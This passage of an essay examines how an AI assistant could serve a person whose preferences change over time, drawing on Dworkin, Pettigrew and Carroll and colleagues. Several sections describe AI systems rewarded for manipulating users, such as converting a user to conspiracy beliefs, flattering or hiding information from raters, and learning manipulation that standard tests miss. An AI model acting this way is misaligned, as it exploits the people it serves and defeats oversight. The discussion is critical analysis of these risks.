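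The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska takes a position between the two in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999). She agrees with Dworkin that what a person values matters more than what she happens to want, but denies that valuing something requires a view of one's whole life. People who value something think it would be a mistake to stop caring about it, and typically feel proud or ashamed depending on how well they live up to it. Many people with moderate Alzheimer's can still do this, even if they can't remember last week or plan the next one. One of her examples is a retired academic who eagerly took part in a psychologist's research and saw it as real work, unlike the games at his day centre. Jaworska thinks that carers should follow the present values of such patients and do the planning that the patients can't. Her argument gives much less reason to follow the present wishes of patients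 who have only passing wants, and Dworkin's case largely holds for them.

Margo's pleasure in sandwiches doesn't show which kind of patient she is. A machine looking after her would have to find out whether she still values anything, which would be hard to tell from her behaviour because a value and a mere want can lead to the same act. Until it knew, Dresser's point about ignorance would be a good reason to give the antibiotics. If giving them turns out to be a mistake, somebody can still withhold treatment the next time she falls ill, but nobody can correct a mistaken decision to let her die.

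### Ulysses contracts

In a different case, Dworkin sides with the later self. A Jehovah's Witness signs a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later weakens and asks for one. When his life is in danger, he does ask. Dworkin thinks the doctors should give him the blood if he is competent when he asks. But if he is temporarily deranged, and would be appalled after recovering to learn what they had done, they would violate his autonomy by giving it.

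The Witness has tried to make what philosophers and doctors call a Ulysses contract. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song draws sailors onto the rocks. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any order to release him. Somebody with bipolar disorder may make a similar arrangement while she is well. She knows that during a manic episode she will feel wonderful, refuse her medicine and spend her savings, so she asks her doctors to treat her at the first signs of one, even if she objects.

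The patient's instructions are easier to defend than the nobleman's promise. She has usually been through several episodes, so she knows what she is ruling out. The episode will end, and she will probably then hold the views she had when she wrote the instructions, whereas the nobleman's ideals may never come back. She can also say then whether she is glad that the doctors followed her instructions, and change them if she isn't.

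It is hard to tell whether the foreseen lapse has happened. A patient may refuse a drug because she is becoming manic, or because it made her ill the last time. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an everyday example. Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget those instructions and order fast food. She might make this same request because she is giving in to temptation, or because she has recovered and decided that she was too strict.

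One remedy is to let people cancel an instruction, but only after a delay. Ana could tell her machine never to sign for a home within a week of her first seeing it, and to drop this rule only after a week's notice. The rule would then hold if an estate agent hurried her for an afternoon, but she could still drop it if her change of mind lasted. This works only if the lapse in judgment is shorter than the delay. It would not help the nobleman, who may want his land back for the rest of his life.

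### A hundred today or 110 tomorrow

Temptation can reverse somebody's preferences without any change in her values. Suppose Ana gives full weight to whatever she receives today and multiplies everything later by 0.7, however much later it is. She has two choices to make about money:

| Choice | Value to her of 100 | Value to her of 110 | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 in 30 days or 110 in 31 days | 70 | 77 | 110 |
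| 100 today or 110 tomorrow | 100 | 77 | 100 |

After 30 days, the first choice has turned into the second. Ana has learned nothing new and her weights are the same, but she now takes the earlier payment she had planned to pass up. Economists call this present bias. Discounting the future at a steady rate would not cause this reversal. If she multiplied a payment's value by 0.99 for each day of delay, 110 would be worth about 9% more to her than 100 received a day earlier, whether the choice was a month away or immediate, so she would wait both times.

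Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite studies that found present bias in how people schedule unpleasant tasks, handle money and keep to medical treatment. The office workers who ordered fruit for next week and then took chocolate on the day showed the same bias.

Should Ana's machine act on her preference for 110 or her preference for 100? On each of the 30 days beforehand she wants to wait for the 110, and the day after taking the 100 she will probably wish she had waited. She wants the smaller sum on only one day. She might also ask the machine to lock in the larger one. Without a lock, she expects to take 100, which is worth 70 to her now. If the lock costs 5, she would get 105 a day later, which is worth 73.5 to her now. She should accept any price below 10.

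Counting days doesn't quite settle which preference should count, because she may have a good reason to choose differently on that one day. If her rent is due that evening, taking the 100 is sensible. A machine would need to check for such a reason, and if it found none, it could treat the switch as a lapse.

It is harder to say how much Ana should care about her future. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) discusses a woman who could raise her monthly pension contribution from £140 to £200. The extra £60 would bring her more happiness in retirement than it does now, but she cares so much less about her retired self than about her present self that she would rather keep it. Some theorists consider such heavy discounting irrational and would correct it, while others treat it like any other preference. Asking the retired woman wouldn't help, since she would approve of nearly any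 sacrifice her younger self made for her.

### Weighing one self against another

If neither the earlier nor the later self should always decide, perhaps both should count. In *Choosing for changing selves*, Pettigrew suggests that a person should treat herself as a kind of corporate body made up of her past, present and future selves. Under his Aggregate Utility Solution, each self has a utility for each outcome and receives a weight, and the person chooses the option with the highest weighted average utility.

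Take the covenant, and suppose that signing is worth +6 to Ana at 50 and −8 to her at 70, compared with not signing. As before, this assumes that the two Anas share a scale. If the 50-year-old has weight w and the 70-year-old has the rest, signing is worth

6w − 8(1 − w)

With equal weights this comes to −1, so the machine should not sign the covenant. If the 50-year-old gets 60% of the weight, it comes to 3.6 − 3.2 = +0.4, and the machine should sign. The answer changes when w, the 50-year-old's weight, passes 4/7, or about 57%.

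So the answer depends almost entirely on the weights, which could plausibly be chosen in several ways. Ana's selves could count equally, or according to how long she holds each view. Under the second method, if she changed her mind at 60 and lived to 85, she would have wanted to protect the field for ten years and to sell it for 25, so the machine shouldn't sign. A follower of Parfit might give less weight to selves who have fewer psychological connections to the Ana of today, which could favour signing. Ana's records don't show which of these methods is correct.

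The machine could ask Ana for the weights, but only the present Ana could answer. She might reasonably give her present self more weight than her other selves, and she might do the same at 70. If the present self always gets 60% of the weight, Ana should sign the covenant at 50. At 70, the same rule makes the covenant worth 0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 8 = −2.4, so she should pay to escape it if she can. This is the same pattern as with the 100 and the 110, but over twenty years.

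Pettigrew imagines Blandine, who wanted for years to be a musician and now wants to study particle physics. On the same day, friends ask her to join a band and a university offers her a place. If her past wishes count for nothing, she should study physics. But a machine that ignored Blandine's old ambition would also have to ignore the views Margo had written down if she no longer held them. If past wishes do count, a long-abandoned ambition might outweigh what someone wants today merely because she held it for so long.

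Ana's selves exist whatever the machine does, but in other cases the decision determines who the future self will be. In Pettigrew's example, Aneri must choose between becoming a police officer and a conservation officer. She values conformity a little more than directing her own work. As she is now, the conservation job would suit her fairly well and police work would frustrate her. But people tend to take on the values of their workplace, so if she joined the police she would probably come to value conformity more. Police work would then suit her slightly better than conservation work ever would.

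Suppose Aneri now rates conservation at 8 and the police at 4. After years in conservation she would still rate it at 8, but as a police officer she would rate the police at 9. If her future self gets half the weight, conservation scores 8 and the police 6.5. The police score higher only if her future self gets more than 80% of the weight. With a weight that high, a machine would recommend almost any life to which Aneri could adapt completely.

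Pettigrew's method clarifies what people disagree about, and a machine could apply it once somebody had supplied the weights. But those weights would be another normative assumption about how to treat Ana.

### When the machine changes the person

A machine that predicts how a person will change may also cause the change. It can then score higher by altering her than by serving her. Carroll and colleagues built a mathematical model of this, which they call a dynamic reward Markov decision process.

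In inverse reinforcement learning and the assistance game, the person's reward function stays the same. Carroll and colleagues let it vary with the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action by the machine can change the world and this state. The same person may therefore score an action differently in different states, and the designer has to decide which state's scores the machine should maximise.

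Their example is Bob, who may see conspiracy theories on his screen. In his natural state he hates them, and scores each showing at −100. But one showing turns him into a believer, and a believer scores each further showing at +100. If the machine then stops, he goes back to his natural state. Suppose doing nothing scores 0. Here are the totals if the machine shows Bob conspiracies three times in a row:

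| Whose scores count | Showing them three times | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at each moment | +100 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +300 | 0 |

The course of action is the same in each row, but it scores very badly by Bob's initial preferences and very well by his final ones. A machine that maximises his final score has a strong incentive to convert him, since a single showing gains it 100 points. Scoring each moment by Bob's preferences at that moment also favours converting him if the machine plans at least three steps ahead, because the later gains make up for the first loss.

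His initial preferences look safer only because Bob began by disliking conspiracy theories. If he already believes them when the machine learns his preferences, it will keep showing them to him under this rule. If he later recovers, the machine will convert him again, because it still uses the believer's scores. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. In their example, a therapy chatbot learns the preferences of Charlie, who currently approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging these patterns, even though Charlie would otherwise have come to question them. Relearning his preferences every few months may not help, because the chatbot will have kept them the same.

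Scoring a machine by a person's initial preferences can even lead it to turn the person against them. Carroll and colleagues adapt another of Parfit's examples, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. If the machine encourages him, he becomes a poet and hates it. If the machine is scored by his original preferences, it should still keep him writing poetry, however miserable he gets.

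The fact that the machine made Bob the believer may not be enough reason to discount his preferences, because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem welcome. If the story were about choral music instead of conspiracy theories, Ana might have found the music dull until somebody took her to a few concerts. The first concert scores −100 and the later ones +100, and most people would be glad that she went. A machine that has only the numbers can't tell which change is corruption and which is education.

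Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find a flaw in each. Under one rule, the machine scores its actions by the preferences the person would have developed without it. This avoids freezing the person's preferences, but the machine would still push Derek towards poetry, and it would not try to help anyone change for the better. Under another rule, the machine considers only the next step, so it has no reason to convert Bob gradually. But it will still show people clickbait, which pleases them at once and disappoints them later.

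The most cautious rule lets the machine act only if every version of the person that could come about would rate its plan at least as highly as doing nothing. Nobody loses under this rule, but very often it prevents the machine from acting, as in Bob's case. Ana's covenant would never be signed, and at 50, watching a builder measure the field next door, she might not think that was cautious. The rule also requires a clear definition of doing nothing, since the machine would have declined the house just by keeping quiet when the seller first offered it.

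Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods already resemble some of these rules. Recommender systems, which choose what people see online, usually maximise clicks at each moment. A language model trained on people's ratings of finished answers may get higher ratings by flattering the raters or hiding information from them, much as a machine judged by Bob's final preferences gains by converting him. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes simulations of a related danger, in which language models trained to win users' approval learned to manipulate particular users in ways that standard tests might not detect. The results show that training can reward such manipulation, but because the users were simulated, they can't show how often it would work on real people.

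### Why her later approval isn't enough

Ana may not be able to catch manipulation by asking herself afterwards whether she is glad of what the machine did. Governments face a similar question about nudges, which steer people towards an option by changing how it is presented. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the people nudged would judge themselves better off afterwards, given time, information and clear heads. L. A. Paul and Sunstein later noticed that a nudge can pass this test by changing people's values. Pettigrew illustrates the problem with his own long hesitation over adopting a child. If the government nudged him into adopting when he would rather stay childless, and he came to love the child and was glad, the nudge would pass only because it had given him new values.

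Pettigrew gives a starker example of why being glad later can be a bad reason for a choice. Deborah wants a baby but has a virus that would very probably cause a child she conceived now to develop an aggressive cancer at around 40. A child she conceived in three months would be safe. She ought to wait, even though if she doesn't, she will love the particular child she has and won't wish she had had another instead.

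The house could have a milder version of the same effect, since Ana may come to prefer whichever life the machine chooses for her. She would then sincerely thank it either way, so her thanks couldn't show that it had chosen well.

Requiring her approval both before and afterwards would rule out the government's nudge, the conversion of Bob and, if Ana expected to be bored, the first concert. Pettigrew's Cheragh could never satisfy this requirement. If she writes her novel, the work will raise her literary standards and she will wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and wish she had.

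### Limits on influence

A machine that lives with somebody for years will influence her whatever it does, so some recent work tries to limit that influence instead of choosing one set of preferences to serve. Kanwal and Tran object that the most cautious of the eight rules would usually have the machine do nothing. In their model, a person has several layers of preference, from momentary wants through goals and identity to lasting values, and the machine tries to improve her well-being within certain limits. One limit caps the total conflict between her layers, which would discourage a machine from repeatedly offering Alice fast food while she was trying to get healthy. Another caps how dissatisfied the person would be when she looks back at the end on everything that happened.

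Bob as a believer would be satisfied when he looked back, so the second limit doesn't protect him. Kanwal and Tran therefore also want to limit manipulation and how far a machine may shift a person's beliefs and preferences. The combination is sensible, but each limit needs a number, and the numbers raise much the same question as Pettigrew's weights. Kanwal and Tran present the model as a starting point and haven't tested it on anybody.

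A machine can also hold a person back without trying to. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, researchers at Google DeepMind model people whose assistants learn their values and, through constant use, pull them back towards what the assistants have learned. For one person and one value, leaving out other people's influence and random changes, each step works like this:

- The machine's picture of her moves a fraction λ of the way towards her present value.
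- Her value moves a fraction α of the way towards the machine's picture, and a fraction w towards what suits her new circumstances.

Say Ana has moved to the town. Her old city outlook is 0, an outlook that suits life by the sea is 1, and w is 0.1. Without a machine, she would get about 65% of the way from 0 to 1 in ten steps. With a machine that pulls at α = 0.4 and learns slowly, at λ = 0.1, she gets only 28% of the way. It keeps suggesting city restaurants and weekend trips to her old choir, and she keeps accepting. If the machine copies her latest value at every step, she gets 53% of the way. Faster learning helps a lot, but the machine still slows her down because it is always one step behind.

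In the full model, people use an assistant more when its picture of them matches their values. Ana would therefore have no reason to distrust a machine that had kept her from changing much. The researchers conclude that assistants should adapt as people change. Because they chose the equations instead of estimating them from real users, the model can show how lock-in might happen but not how strong it would be.

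Adapting quickly is also risky, because the machine may mistake a bad week for a lasting change in values. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, calls this the Anchoring Problem. A personal AI adviser can "drop anchor" and keep to the values its user started with, or "chase the horizon" and follow whatever she values now. Lang thinks it should do neither automatically, but should keep one picture of the user as she is and another of the person she wants to become, and revise both. When her behaviour departs from what she has said she values, it should ask her whether she is giving in to weakness or has reconsidered. It should accept a radical change only for an equally strong reason, such as an experience that has transformed her.

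This would suit Alice, and it might have suited the nobleman's wife, who could have asked her husband, before refusing him, what had changed his mind. It wouldn't help Margo, who can't have such a conversation. The conversation also influences the user, since an adviser that questions every new wish and never an old one will tend to keep her from changing.

People may also have preferences about how their preferences change, which Franklin and colleagues distinguish from meta-preferences. Pettigrew's Giang has both. He values seriousness in everything but would like to value it slightly less, and he expects that spending time with his friend Gail, who gets the balance right, will loosen him up. If a machine suggested dinner with Gail and explained why, it would be helping him change in a way he already wants. It would be manipulating him if it secretly filled his evenings with comedies to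 get the same result. Franklin and colleagues count learning and deliberate work on one's own character as acceptable causes of change, and manipulation and induced addiction as unacceptable.

Ana could write in her notes, for example, that she doesn't mind if living somewhere new changes her, but that the machine must never choose a home because she would be easier to please there, and must tell her whenever it tries to alter her habits. These rules would forbid what happened to Bob but allow the concerts. They wouldn't settle what to do about the field, because Ana could want different things at 50 and 70 without anyone manipulating her. At 70 she may also disagree with her earlier rules about how she was allowed to change.
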